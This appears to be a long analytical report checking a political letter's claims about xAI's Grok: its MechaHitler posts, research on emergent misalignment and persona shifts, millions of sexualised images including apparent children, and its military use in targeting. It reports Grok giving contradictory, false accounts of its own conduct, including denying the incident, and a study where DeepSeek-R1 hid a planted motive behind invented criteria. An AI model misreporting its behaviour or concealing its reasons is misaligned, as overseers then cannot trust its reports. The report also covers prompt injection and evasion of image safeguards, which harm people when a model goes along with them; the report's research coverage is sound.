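This explanation is weak evidence because Grok also gave others, and they cannot all be true. It described the name MechaHitler as "pure satire". In another reply, quoted in *Grok praises Hitler, gives credit to Musk for removing “woke filters”*, it credited Musk's updates with having "unchained my truth-seeking side". According to *Grok Is the Latest in a Long Line of Chatbots* (Mazurov, 2025), Grok told users in the following days that the incident had never happened. After xAI published its own explanation, Grok repeated it, writing that a bug had made it "an unwitting echo for extremist posts".

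Experiments show the same weakness. In *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So* (2026), researchers planted a private motive in the text given to DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that writes out its reasoning before it answers. In one test, the planted text told the model to omit Abraham Lincoln from a list because of hatred of humans. The model noted this in its reasoning and obeyed, but its final answer attributed the list to scholarly criteria and didn't mention the instruction. The researchers knew the real cause because they had planted it, whereas only xAI is in a position to know the cause of Grok's behavior.

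### Did Grok call for a second Holocaust?

The letter also states that Grok "advocated for a second Holocaust". The recorded posts largely support this. When a user asked what Hitler would do to stop Jewish activists from stirring up hatred of white people, Grok replied that Hitler would round them up, take away their rights and "eliminate the threat through camps and worse" (The Ringer, 2025).

Grok went on to call the approach effective "because it's total" and to warn against half-hearted responses. These additions turn what could otherwise pass for a crude description of what Hitler did into a recommendation. The New York Times read the post in much the same way, in a passage that 512 Pixels' *Grok Goes Full Nazi* quotes.

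The words "second Holocaust" were used by people describing the posts and do not appear in the posts that these reports quote. The letter also omits how the answers came about. NPR reports that neo-Nazi accounts goaded Grok into them, and both the Hitler answer and the one about camps followed leading questions. "Advocated" is a fair word for the text, but a reader of the letter might think Grok raised the idea unprompted, and the record does not support that for the posts about genocide.

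### How a small change can alter a whole character

Research from 2025 and 2026 helps explain how three lines of instruction could turn a fact-checking tool into a character called MechaHitler. A language model learns from text by many kinds of writers, so it can continue text in the voice of many characters. Post-training makes the helpful assistant the default character, but a prompt can move the model away from it.

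*The Assistant Axis* (2026) gives examples from Llama 3.3 70B, a downloadable model from Meta. Researchers told the model that it was a bitter person who bullied others online, and asked how it would express its frustrations. It gave a detailed plan for fake accounts and public humiliation. When they repeated the prompt while nudging the model's internal calculations toward its usual assistant character, it produced mild remarks about how successful people can be annoying. These are selected examples, so they show that the shift can happen but not how often.

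*Political Ideology Shifts in Large Language Models* (2025) gave seven downloadable models 200,000 invented descriptions of people to imitate, and measured how their answers changed on a questionnaire with two political axes. Larger models shifted further and took more polarized positions. A larger model may therefore be easier to shift from its default politics, though the tests were only in English and used a Western questionnaire.

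Changes in training can have still broader effects. In 2025 Jan Betley and colleagues trained models on computer code with security flaws and found that the models then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to code, an effect they called emergent misalignment. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) reports that the rate of harmful answers was 20% on eight selected questions and 6% on 48 questions the team had fixed in advance. The 6% is the better guide to how common the effect was, because the team could not have picked those questions for their striking results. When Betley's team presented the same code as material for a security course, the effect largely disappeared. The models had apparently learned something about the kind of person who would hand over unsafe code without a warning.

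Later experiments found higher rates. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) trained Llama 3.3 70B on risky financial advice, and the model's share of misaligned answers rose from zero to 40.7%. Its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

The work on a "persona subspace" tested whether the bad character was already in the model before the harmful training. A model represents text as long lists of numbers, and some patterns in those numbers go with particular kinds of behavior. The researchers found a pattern in Qwen2.5-14B, a fairly small Chinese model, that four unrelated kinds of harmful training all drew on. Blocking it during training reduced misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, while adding it to a model that had received no harmful training caused up to 45.4% of answers to be misaligned. If Grok resembles Qwen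 in this respect, ordinary training had already made it able to write like an extremist, and nobody needed to teach it to.

Researchers still disagree about why this happens. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) sets out three rival explanations: a hidden persona, the intentions the data implies, and the mechanics of training. It also notes that measured rates change substantially when different judges score the same answers, so percentages from separate experiments should not be ranked against each other.

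Most of this research concerns training, whereas xAI says it changed only Grok's instructions. Grok's rapid change fits xAI's account better, since a new prompt takes effect immediately. The closest parallel is probably *Emergent Misalignment via In-Context Learning* (2025). It reports that narrow examples placed in a prompt can produce broad misalignment without any training. The training results are more relevant to Musk's plan to rewrite Grok's source material. An edit meant to correct a few political answers could change the model's behavior on subjects the editor never considered.

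### What xAI changed, and what came back

xAI reported that it had deleted the restored instructions, rebuilt the system, and added monitoring and checks before release. It promised to publish the new system prompt for Grok on X. It also ran the repaired system on simulations of the threads that had set off the posts. That was a sensible test, because a general one can miss a problem that appears only in certain settings. *Knowingly Wrong* (2026) describes work by Dubiński and colleagues in which further, harmless training hid emergent misalignment from standard tests but left it intact on prompts that resembled the original harmful data.

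Outsiders can read the published prompt, but they have to take xAI's word for the rest. xAI had made similar promises in May 2025, after an employee's change to the prompt led Grok to raise false claims of "white genocide" in South Africa. The company said then that it would stop anyone from altering prompts without review. In July, a group of senators asked which checks xAI had actually put in place, in a letter published by Senator Hickenlooper's office, *Task Force Letter to xAI re Grok Antisemitism* (2025).

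The next failure came within days, from a different part of the system. Over the weekend of the apology, users found that Grok 4 Heavy, a new version that cost $300 a month, gave its surname as "Hitler". Willison (2025) reproduces xAI's explanation that Grok has no surname, so it searched the web for one and found a viral meme about MechaHitler. The meme had come from the first scandal. xAI adjusted the prompts again, but a chatbot with live search can still pick up whatever people are writing about it.

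Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust in May 2025, before any of the July changes. In November, French authorities opened an investigation into French-language answers from Grok that promoted Holocaust denial, which is a crime in France, according to Swindle (2026) in *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. The 16-hour fault in July cannot have caused either case.

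In August 2026 Grok falsely accused Musk himself and called for an assassination. IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Blames 'Prompt-Injection Glitch' After Falsely Accusing Creator* (2026) attributes to the chatbot, in its headline, the explanation that this was caused by prompt injection, which means planting text that a model mistakes for instructions. That is plausible given how Grok reads threads, but like the explanation about "Elon's recent tweaks", it is weak evidence because it came from Grok itself.

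### How later versions scored

The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), a US organization that campaigns against antisemitism, has published the broadest comparison, *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026). Between August and October 2025, soon after the July posts, ADL researchers held 4,181 conversations with each of six chatbots, imitating ordinary users rather than people trying to provoke the models. Claude scored 80 out of 100, ChatGPT 57, DeepSeek 50, Gemini 49, Llama 31 and Grok 21.

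A low ADL score means that a chatbot seldom objects to hateful material or corrects it, which is a fault but a lesser one than praising Hitler. The score does not measure how often a chatbot produces antisemitism unprompted. Outside the survey questions, ADL gave the most credit to answers that identified a request as harmful and explained why. Some prompts asked for the strongest evidence for and against a hateful claim, and a model that only supplied both sides would score badly.

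Critics also dispute ADL's definitions, especially its treatment of some anti-Zionist statements as antisemitic. Digitpatrox's *Grok is the most antisemitic chatbot according to the ADL* reports that these critics include some ADL staff. This dispute cannot explain Grok's result, because Grok scored below 35 in all three categories, including the one for traditional antisemitic claims such as Holocaust denial or Jewish control of the media.

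Grok's performance depended heavily on the format of the question. It usually recognized the problem when asked directly whether it agreed with an anti-Jewish statement. When asked to summarize a document containing such material, it scored zero in several combinations of category and question type, and it failed almost completely with images. A short quiz would have missed these failures. The summary results are more worrying for an office that uses a chatbot to condense reports, since Grok could pass along a document's slant without comment.

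In March 2026 ADL tested Grok 4.1, ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude for *Lost in Translation* (2026), asking about antisemitism and the Iran war in English and Persian. Grok's English answers firmly rejected the suggestion that Trump was a "puppet for the Jews". Its Persian answers hedged, and one denied it only in the "simple, conspiracy-driven sense". All four chatbots did worse in Persian, but Grok stood out for citing X users with no apparent expertise as if they were news organizations, including the owner of a Star Trek fan account.

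The Persian study gave no overall scores, so it cannot show whether Grok has improved on its 21 points. The English answers are encouraging, but they cover only a few questions, of the direct kind that Grok already handled well in 2025. ADL warned that its index reflected a single point in time and that newer versions might score differently.

*Grok Calls Out Elon Musk for Chumming Around With an Actual Nazi* (Landymore, 2026) reports that in November 2026 Grok criticized Musk for friendly exchanges with a Nazi on X. One such reply is hard to reconcile with the idea that Musk has fixed Grok's views on the subject, but it may equally be another case of a chatbot taking its tone from the conversation around it.

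## How did Grok come to produce millions of sexualised images?

xAI switched Grok off on X within a day of its worst antisemitic posts. Its response was slower almost six months later, when people began using Grok to undress strangers in photographs. The feature stayed open to everyone on X for more than a week, and Grok published the results itself.

Grok generates pictures by passing a user's request, along with any photograph, to a model trained to make images from them. In December 2025, xAI built its image-editing tools into X. Anyone with an account could then tag Grok beneath someone else's photograph and ask for a change, and Grok would post the altered picture in reply.

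In the New York Times article *Elon Musk's Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images*, Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) trace the surge in Grok's images to 31 December, when Musk shared pictures Grok had made, including one of himself. They counted 311,762 images from Grok's account in the nine days before Musk's posts and more than 4.4 million in the next nine. Many users asked Grok to remove clothing from photographs of women and children or to sexualise them in other ways. Some of the women were actresses, musicians or influencers, but others appeared to be ordinary users of the network.

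Women whose photographs Grok had altered protested on X that they had never given permission. Staying off X did not protect people, because others could post pictures of them or their children, as Riana Pfefferkorn, who studies technology policy at Stanford, pointed out in PBS's *Musk's Grok AI faces more scrutiny after generating sexual deepfake images*.

Software for faking nude pictures already existed, but its users had to find the tool, make the picture and then look for an audience. Grok replaced these steps with one public request. On an average afternoon in early January, Grok's account posted more images than the 43,000 videos that Mr. Deepfakes, once among the largest forums for sexual fakes of real people, held at its peak in 2023. The two totals are not directly comparable, because a video takes more work to make than a still image.

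### Where the figures of 3 million and 23,000 come from

Raskin and Garcia take their figures from the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a British nonprofit that studies online hate and disinformation. The Center took a random sample of 20,000 images that Grok produced on X between 29 December and 8 January, and used AI to help sort them. It counted images as sexualised if, for example, they showed a person in a sexual position or in revealing clothing such as underwear or swimwear.

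The Decoder's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot Grok flooded X with millions of sexualized images* reproduces the counts from the sample, which contained 12,995 sexualised images, including 101 that appeared to show children. Grok had produced about 4.62 million images in total, so each image in the sample represented about 231 on X. Multiplying the counts by 231 gives about 3 million sexualised images, including about 23,300 that appeared to show children. The Center's more exact figure for the latter is 23,338.

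The figure for children is much less precise because it depends on so few pictures. Another random sample of the same size would probably have contained a slightly different number. For something this rare, the count typically varies by about its square root, which is 10 here. Statisticians usually allow about twice that in each direction, which gives a range of 81 to 121 pictures in the sample, or roughly 19,000 to 28,000 on X. The same calculation gives a margin of about 1% for the 3 million total.

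This margin covers only chance variation in which images were sampled. Sorting mistakes could matter just as much, since age is hard to judge from a picture. If the Center had wrongly marked one in every thousand of the other images as a sexualised child, those errors would account for about 20 of the 101. Missed cases would make the estimate too low. Outsiders can check the Center's arithmetic, but they can't easily check its judgment of those 101 pictures because circulating them could be a crime.

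The Center's definition depends on what a picture shows, so the 3 million may include images of invented people as well as altered photographs of real ones, and some of the images were probably legal. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) refers to "at least" 23,000 images of child sexual abuse, which is too strong because 23,000 is the middle of a range and the Center's category is broader than the legal one. The letter's wording, an estimated 23,000 images "depicting children", is more careful.

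The New York Times made its own estimate by running 525,000 of Grok's images through two AI models, one to find pictures of women and one to classify them as sexual or not. Its reporters then checked a selection by eye.

| | Center for Countering Digital Hate | Conger and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Period | 29 December to 8 January (11 days) | 31 December to 8 January (9 days) |
| Total images | About 4.6 million | More than 4.4 million |
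| Images examined | Random sample of 20,000 | 525,000, posted 1–7 January |
| Who was counted | Men, women and children | Women |
| Share sexualised | 65% | At least 41% |
| Estimate | About 3 million | At least 1.8 million |

The two extra days explain little of the 1.2 million gap, since they added only about 200,000 images of any kind. Most of the gap must come from whom each team counted and how readily it called a picture sexual. The newspaper described its figure as conservative, so the two estimates are compatible, and "millions" is a fair summary of both. The newspaper examined more images, but that does not make its estimate better, because chance variation is already tiny in a sample of 20,000.

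The New York Times article gives no separate estimate for children, so the figure of 23,000 depends on the Center alone. Musk sued the Center in 2023 over its research on hate speech at X. A court dismissed the suit, and his appeal was pending in January 2026. That history is a reason to look closely at the Center's method, but the newspaper's independent count makes it unlikely that the Center invented the scale of the problem. Both counts leave out pictures that people made privately in Grok's app or on its website, so the full number was probably higher.

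### The safeguards that xAI loosened or lacked

A company can block such images by refusing certain requests, refusing to edit photographs of real people, or scanning the finished image before anyone sees it. The biggest AI developers have typically set strict limits of this kind, according to *Elon Musk’s xAI mission tried to boost users*, the Washington Post investigation that the letter cites. Its reporters, Siddiqui, Tiku and Dwoskin, interviewed more than half a dozen former employees of X and xAI, some of them anonymously, and obtained internal documents.

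By their account, xAI employs hundreds of "AI tutors" in post-training, who label Grok's outputs to improve them. The company at first told several teams to skip sexual material so that Grok would not learn to make it. By the summer of 2025 it had changed that rule, and one person who worked on the image generator was told that labeling AI-made nudes was acceptable. This person had often seen requests to undress someone since that spring, and estimated that Grok complied with about 90% of them.

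The 90% figure is one worker's impression. If it is roughly right, Grok would already make these pictures months before December, and the launch on X mainly gave it a vast audience. xAI had also had a public warning in June 2025, when users complained that Grok was altering photographs of real women. One post on X about it drew more than 27 million views.

X's defenses were not designed to catch new images. Social networks usually find child abuse material by comparing each upload with a database of pictures investigators have already identified. This works well for copies, but a picture Grok has just made has no match in the database. Safety staff at X repeatedly warned managers that the AI tools could produce illegal images of children or celebrities, and had trouble finding out which team at xAI to tell.

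xAI's safety team, which dealt with the gravest risks, had two or three people for most of 2025, compared with dozens at rivals such as OpenAI. A few senior leaders shared much of the remaining responsibility for preventing harm, and three of them announced in early December that they were leaving.

Grok's instructions may have made matters worse. *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images* (Rankin, 2026) describes a lawsuit in which Virginia alleges that xAI used its published system prompt to tell Grok to "assume good intent", placed few restrictions on sexual content, and told Grok that some words suggesting youth did not necessarily mean a minor. This last instruction would make Grok less likely to refuse requests that might involve minors, where a mistake is most serious. Much of the rest of the lawsuit draws on news reports, so it adds little independent confirmation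 of what former employees told the Washington Post.

### Musk's part in the decision

Raskin and Garcia write that Musk "reportedly directed" Grok's engineers to embrace making sexualised material. The Washington Post article reports that xAI embraced such material as part of a push for popularity that Musk led, but it reports no order from him to do so.

They do report that Musk applied pressure. In the spring of 2025 he became a constant presence at xAI's offices and sometimes slept there. He repeatedly promoted a measure called "user active seconds" in meetings, which tracks how long people spend talking to Grok. Weeks after he arrived, xAI released Ani, a flirtatious animated companion whose hidden instructions were to demand the user's complete devotion. The company also asked job candidates whether they would be comfortable working with explicit material.

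xAI staff received a waiver about sexual and disturbing content weeks before Musk officially left his government post, so the change had begun before he was free to work at the company full-time. But he owned xAI throughout, and two people told the reporters that he had pressed for growth.

Ashley St. Clair, a writer who has a child with Musk, said he often showed her messages in which he urged xAI's engineers to make Grok "more 'based'", slang for defiantly unconcerned with what others think. St. Clair was not a neutral witness, since she was in a custody dispute with Musk and had sued over sexual images that Grok made of her. The messages she describes do not mention sexual images. They support the general claim that Musk gave instructions about Grok's character, but not the letter's claim about a specific instruction.

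Musk and xAI did not answer the Washington Post's detailed questions. In public, Musk said he was "not aware of any naked underage images generated by Grok" and that Grok would refuse to produce anything illegal. He blamed unexpected results on "adversarial hacking" of prompts and promised to fix such bugs at once. His remark about naked images could be true even if the Center's count is right, because the Center also included children in revealing clothing. The hacking explanation is much less convincing, because although some users traded tricks for getting around Grok's limits, Grok produced millions of these pictures in response to ordinary public requests.

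As use surged, Grok rose into the top ten free apps in Apple's US store, and its average daily downloads worldwide in the first 19 days of January were 72% higher than in the same part of December. Musk boasted about the app rankings while the criticism was growing. His boasts show that he was pleased with the growth, but they don't show that he planned the scandal to achieve it. Vergnolle links to a Le Monde report that French prosecutors suspect he encouraged the controversy to raise X's value.

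### What the restrictions achieved

On 8 January X limited image generation through Grok's account to paying users, and the number of images fell sharply. Virginia argues in its lawsuit that this merely made the abuse profitable. On 14 January X announced that nobody could use the account to make images of real people in revealing clothing. Siddiqui and colleagues describe a further promise to block such images on X and in the Grok app wherever they are illegal.

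Journalists soon found gaps. Conger and colleagues reported that the account now ignored most requests for swimwear but still produced somewhat milder pictures, while the app and website kept making sexual content in private. The Washington Post found that US users could still make revealing images of real people in the app. Deletion was also slow, with 29% of the images of children in the Center's sample still online on 15 January, according to Engadget's *Grok generated an estimated 3 million sexualized images*.

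The problem continued after the winter. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) describes a Wired investigation that found dozens of sexual fakes of celebrities and an American politician on Grok's website in June. Instructions for evading the restrictions were also circulating openly. The News International's *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content* (2026) cites undated Reuters tests in which Grok sexualised pictures of people even after users told it that the people pictured did not consent.

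These tests show that the restrictions can fail, but they don't measure how often. On X itself, the fall in volume suggests that even a crude limit worked quite well once the company imposed one, which makes the decision to launch without one harder to excuse.

### Investigations and lawsuits

More than ten months after the surge, no regulator or court is known to have made a final ruling on the images. Britain's communications regulator, Ofcom, opened its case on 12 January, and its *Investigation into X Internet Unlimited Company* (2026) still lists the case as open. Digital Policy Alert records that Ofcom decided in February that xAI was outside its jurisdiction, so the case now covers Grok only as part of X. Ofcom therefore appears unable to act on the separate Grok app, where journalists found some of the weakest restrictions.

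In October Ofcom dropped the child-access part of the case for now, after X fixed a fault that had let unverified users see pornography. It is now focusing on X's duties to protect people from illegal content, including intimate images shared without consent and child abuse material. If Ofcom finds grounds to believe X broke the law, it must first issue a provisional notice and let X respond. The maximum fine is £18 million or 10% of worldwide revenue, whichever is greater.

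The European Commission opened a formal investigation on 26 January, PBS reported, and had not reached a decision by early December. The Digital Services Act, the EU's main law on online platforms, requires the largest platforms to assess the risks their services create. Vergnolle, a legal scholar, found that none of X's three annual reports mentioned Grok as a risk, and that one rated the spread of child abuse material as a "low risk item". She argues that the law required X to assess Grok because Grok is either part of X or closely enough related to it. If the Commission agrees, X's omission could be easier to prove than any intention behind Grok's design. A separate EU ban on AI tools for undressing people took effect the week her article came out.

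France has a broader criminal case against X over alleged abuse of algorithms and fraudulent data. Musk did not appear for questioning on 20 April. Reuters' *Paris public prosecutor opens judicial investigation into Elon Musk and X* (2026) reports that the prosecutor then handed the case to investigating judges and asked them to place Musk, his companies and Linda Yaccarino, X's former chief executive, under formal investigation.

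In the United States, California's attorney general opened an investigation in January, and Virginia and Oregon sued on 23 November under their consumer protection laws. Both states argue that Musk's companies misled the public about safeguards, and Virginia is seeking $2,500 for each willful violation. xAI, which now calls itself SpaceX Super Intelligence, replied that such images have "no place on X or in Grok" and that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" misused the tool. 24matins' *Un utilisateur de Grok poursuivi par xAI* (2026) reports that the company also sued a Grok user, a 67-year-old man in Texas, over sexual images of adults and children.

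Victims have also sued xAI in a proposed class action, alleging that it did not adequately report suspected child abuse material to the national clearinghouse, which US law requires it to do. According to the complaint, as summarized by Michigan Public (2026) and Ars Technica's *Lawsuit* (2026), a Wyoming man used Grok to make about 7,000 explicit images of his stepdaughter, who is now in her twenties, from a photograph taken when she was 11. Raskin and Garcia call her his "11-year-old stepdaughter" and present the allegation as fact, though no court is known to have ruled on it, and the man died in March.

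A lawsuit reported in August alleges more than missing safeguards. *Pédocriminalité : cette plainte pourrait forcer Elon Musk à détruire Grok* (Jonniaux, 2026) describes a victim's claim that xAI trained its model on images of her abuse. The claim is unproven. If it is true, better filters would not fix the problem, because the images would already have shaped the model.

According to Clubic, SpaceX put the legal risks connected with Grok at more than €460 million in the filing for its stock market listing.

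### Relevance to a president's questions

Grok made these images by altering photographs as users asked. A request to alter a photograph has no true or false answer, so even 3 million such images don't show whether Grok was right about Maduro's popularity or would be right about the next foreign leader.

The images are much better evidence of how xAI weighs safety against use. The company had internal warnings and months of public complaints before it offered the editing tool to everyone on X. A careful company can misjudge a launch, but xAI also chose to leave the tool available to paying customers for almost a week when the abuse was already obvious, which is difficult to explain as an oversight.

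This gives some support to the letter's claim that designers can shape a chatbot to serve commercial ends. The apparent aim was to attract more users and keep them longer, and the evidence does not connect the images to any policy that Musk favors. It also does not settle whether xAI is more careful with the versions it sells to government, though Senator Elizabeth Warren cited the images in a letter to the Pentagon about Grok's access to classified systems (*Warren (2026)*).

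Raskin and Garcia go too far when they describe Grok as having a "predilection for child pornography". A chatbot with such a preference would tend to produce these pictures when users had asked for something else. The evidence instead points to users making requests that Grok failed to refuse. In the Center's sample, about one image in 200 appeared to be a sexualised picture of a child. That is a grave failure, since the only acceptable number is zero, but it is not evidence of a preference. "Child pornography" is also a legal term, and some of the pictures the Center counted may fall outside it.

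The phrase also weakens the Democrats' own argument. They complain that the people who control a chatbot can make it serve their purposes, and the strongest evidence for this is the decisions xAI's managers made about training, staffing and safeguards. Attributing the images to the chatbot's tastes draws attention away from those decisions.

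## Does the US military use Grok, and did it cause the errors the letter cites?

The US military does use Grok, and the Pentagon's head of AI has said in a sworn statement that its uses include targeting. No public evidence shows that Grok caused either of the military errors in the letter. Nobody has named the chatbot behind the false report about a Chinese ship. The evidence comes closer for the strike on the Iranian school, which happened during four days of bombing for which the government has given Grok some of the credit.

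### Grok's route onto military networks

In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded xAI a contract of up to $200 million to develop "agentic AI workflows", meaning software that carries out multi-step tasks with little supervision. xAI may have earned much less than the maximum. Air Force Times notes that other AI companies also received contracts. In a letter to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, Warren cites an NBC News report in which a former defense employee described xAI as a late addition to the group. NBC also reported that the company lacked the track record that usually leads to such contracts.

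The Pentagon and xAI later reached a deal to give Grok access to classified systems, by 23 February 2026 according to an Axios report that Warren cites. This was a bigger step than the contract, because a model on a classified network can work with secret intelligence as well as public information. The war on Iran, which the Pentagon calls Operation Epic Fury, began on 28 February.

| Date | Event |
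|---|---|
| July 2025 | Pentagon awards xAI a contract of up to $200 million |
| 23 February 2026 | Axios reports a deal to use Grok in classified systems |
| 28 February 2026 | War on Iran begins; a missile hits a school in Minab |
| Spring 2026 | False intelligence report about a Chinese ship |
| 15 June 2026 | Pentagon's AI chief describes Grok's military use in a court declaration |
| 31 August 2026 | Grok joins the Pentagon's department-wide AI portal |

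Grok Gov relies on "derivatives" of xAI's commercial models, according to Spill's *US used Musk’s Grok AI to deploy 2000 munitions during Iran war*. A derivative keeps much of what the original learned in training, but its developer can change its instructions, train it further and give it other sources to search. The faulty instructions that xAI blamed for the Hitler posts were in the software that prepares X posts for Grok, which a military version would have no obvious need for. A weakness from training could carry over more easily. Grok's public failures are therefore a reason to test Grok Gov closely, but they can't show how it behaves.

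### The false report about a Chinese ship

In the spring of 2026, US forces received an intelligence report that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons program. The letter cites the CNN article that broke the story on 18 September, *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026). The military began preparing to intercept the ship. Aircraft were in the air, and two of CNN's four sources said armed personnel were getting ready to board. Officials then reexamined the underlying intelligence, found that a chatbot had misidentified the cargo, and stopped the operation. *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) gives a detailed summary.

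The mistake began when an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence on the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot reportedly combined public information with classified signals intelligence (intercepted communications and other electronic signals) and produced a wrong conclusion. The analyst then used AI again to turn the finding into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

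The second use of AI may have done as much damage as the first. Readers of a standard report assume from its familiar format that someone has weighed the sources, but AI can produce that format without anyone doing so. An officer would probably have been more suspicious of the raw chatbot exchange than of a finished report containing the same claim.

Accounts differ on who misidentified the cargo. Schuler writes that the chatbot did, while The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) attributes the error to the analyst. Both can be right, because the chatbot made the error and the analyst passed it on. One of CNN's sources called the report "entirely false" and said it "almost started a war". CNN could not determine what the ship was carrying, so the public has only the sources' word for how wrong the report was.

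Neither the Pentagon nor Special Operations Command Pacific responded to CNN's requests for comment.

Schuler's account names no AI product. *CNN爆料：美军被AI误导，险些冲上中国船只* (2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper 环球时报 (Global Times), cites CNN's report that someone familiar with the military's AI systems thought the chatbot was probably a commercial model under a different name. The newspaper has an interest in a story that embarrasses the US military, and the remark is an informed guess at best.

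The chatbot had access to signals intelligence, so it probably ran on a classified network. If so, Grok is one of a few models it could have been. The Justice Department's June court filing, *The United States’ Motion for Intervention and Dismissal* (2026), describes Grok as one of only three leading commercial models suitable for critical operations on Secret and Top Secret networks.

The odds that the chatbot was Grok are not one in three, because Grok's deal for classified systems was only weeks or a few months old at the time of the incident, and Anthropic's Claude was already in use there. The analyst may also have used an older or less capable model that wouldn't appear on the government's list. If the analyst used the Pentagon's department-wide AI portal, the chatbot was not Grok, because officials announced Grok's arrival there on 31 August, months after the incident (Vincent, 2026,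 *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*).

### The strike on the school in Minab

On 28 February, the first day of the war, a missile struck the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school for girls in Minab, in southern Iran. According to the letter, at least 123 children were killed. Fresh Air, an NPR interview program, reported more than 165 dead, most of them schoolgirls, and identified the weapon as a US Tomahawk. *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that a United Nations mission counted 157 deaths and found grounds to believe the strike was a war crime. In September, the US military had still not officially acknowledged responsibility, according to *U.S. Expands AI Reviews Following Deadly Iran School Strike* (The Yeshiva World, 2026).

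The earliest explanation involved old data more than AI. Sources briefed on preliminary findings told CNN that US Central Command, which runs operations in the Middle East, had created the target coordinates from outdated intelligence. The Defense Intelligence Agency had supplied that intelligence without updating it to show that the site now contained a school. Military Times reports that lawmakers then asked whether a human had verified the target.

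EconoTimes notes that Bloomberg later reported that the Maven Smart System had recommended the school site as a target. US forces use Maven, a software system, to combine intelligence and help select targets. The journalist Katrina Manson explained in a Carnegie Endowment interview that the project began with computer vision, AI that picks out objects in camera images. Language models were added later. A recommendation from Maven could therefore reflect image recognition, a language model, a database entry, or some combination.

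The letter blurs this distinction. The Korea Times quotes Raskin and Garcia as writing that Americans have a right to know if the military killed children because of "the faulty advice of an AI chatbot". They don't claim that this happened, but Bloomberg's finding about Maven doesn't show that a chatbot gave any advice about the school.

The explanations are compatible. If a database wrongly listed the building as a military site, software using that database could recommend it as a target, and a person could then approve the recommendation without noticing the error. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* summarizes a Los Angeles Times investigation that found the military had missed a note identifying the site as a school. Central Command reviewed its targets before the campaign, but it is unclear whether anyone started an optional further vetting procedure.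 A former senior intelligence official told the newspaper that skipping that step on the first day of a campaign would be unthinkable.

AI may have contributed mainly by increasing the number of targets. Military Times, citing The Washington Post, reports that in the first 24 hours the software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped the United States hit more than 1,000 targets. That averages one target every 86 seconds. Officers had reviewed targets beforehand, so that average doesn't measure how long anyone spent checking the school. But with the same staff and deadline, a longer list leaves less time to check each target.

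The same outdated record might have led to a missile strike on the school even without AI. David Petraeus, a retired general and former head of Central Command, said on 23 October that AI had helped with targeting but that he believed a human made the final decision. He was speaking from outside the investigation, and his view doesn't establish how much the recommendation influenced whoever approved the strike.

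The Pentagon has not published its findings on the Iran school strike. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike* reports that an investigation began in March and included interviews with service members involved in the strike. In July, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike* (Stewart and Ali, 2026) reported that members of Congress were demanding the results. When Petraeus spoke in October, the findings were still unpublished and the role of AI was unresolved. No later finding appears to have linked Grok to either military case.

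### The declaration in a pollution lawsuit

The most detailed public account of Grok's military use comes from a dispute over gas turbines. In April 2026 the NAACP, a civil rights organization, sued xAI and its subsidiary MZX Tech under the Clean Air Act. Earthjustice, one of the groups representing the NAACP, says the companies were running 27 turbines in Southaven, Mississippi, without an air permit. The turbines power data centers that xAI uses for Grok. Mississippi's environmental agency had decided the turbines didn't need a permit.

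The NAACP asked the court to stop xAI from running the turbines until it had the required permits, and to impose penalties of $124,426 for each day of violation. On 15 June the Justice Department moved to join the case and have it dismissed. It attached a declaration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and artificial intelligence officer, to support its argument that the lawsuit threatened national security. Route Fifty's *Department of Justice sides with Elon Musk’s xAI in Southaven lawsuit* (2026) notes that the motion came days after SpaceX, xAI's parent company, held the largest initial public offering in history.

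In the declaration, Stanley called Grok's continued operation a matter of "paramount national security" and said Grok Gov was deployed in Maven for "targeting, intelligence, readiness, and recruitment". He also claimed that US forces were able to "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours", a period Air Force Times identifies as the first four days of combat.

Many headlines credited Grok with all 2,000 strikes, and the government's lawyers encouraged that reading by writing in their memorandum that Grok, "through" Maven, had enabled the strikes. Arab News' *Elon Musk’s AI tool Grok was used in strikes against Iran* quotes the same passage with Maven Smart Systems as the subject. In that version, Stanley credited Maven as a whole with the 2,000 targets and then called the result "a testament" to Grok Gov's efficiency gains. He linked Grok to the strikes but did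 not say that it chose the targets.

Air Force Times reports that Stanley did not elaborate on how operators used Grok in combat. A language model inside Maven might summarize intelligence, search documents, draft paperwork or suggest what to hit, and an error would have very different consequences in each job. Stanley also wrote that Maven's users process nearly two billion tokens (fragments of text), or about 1.5 billion words, on the top-secret network every day. That figure is for Maven's users in general, so Grok's share of the work can't be determined from it.

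The 2,000 strikes in four days work out to about one target every three minutes, which measures speed, not accuracy. Even if 99.9% of the targets had been correct, two would have been wrong, and one wrong target is enough for an error on the scale of Minab.

#### Was Grok in Maven on the day of the school strike?

Stanley's declaration was about efficiency, but the missile hit the school in Minab on the first of the four days he described. If Grok was already helping Maven's users by then, it was part of the targeting system on the day of the strike. This wouldn't show that Grok had anything to do with hitting the school, but it is a closer link than anything Raskin and Garcia cite.

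Other evidence suggests that Grok's role in those first days was small. Axios had reported the deal for classified systems only five days before the war, which left little time to install a new model, test it and train people to use it. About three weeks into the fighting, Fresh Air named Claude as the model running inside Maven. Arab News also writes that Claude initially powered the system. Maven may have offered both models at once, or Grok may have been added during the campaign.

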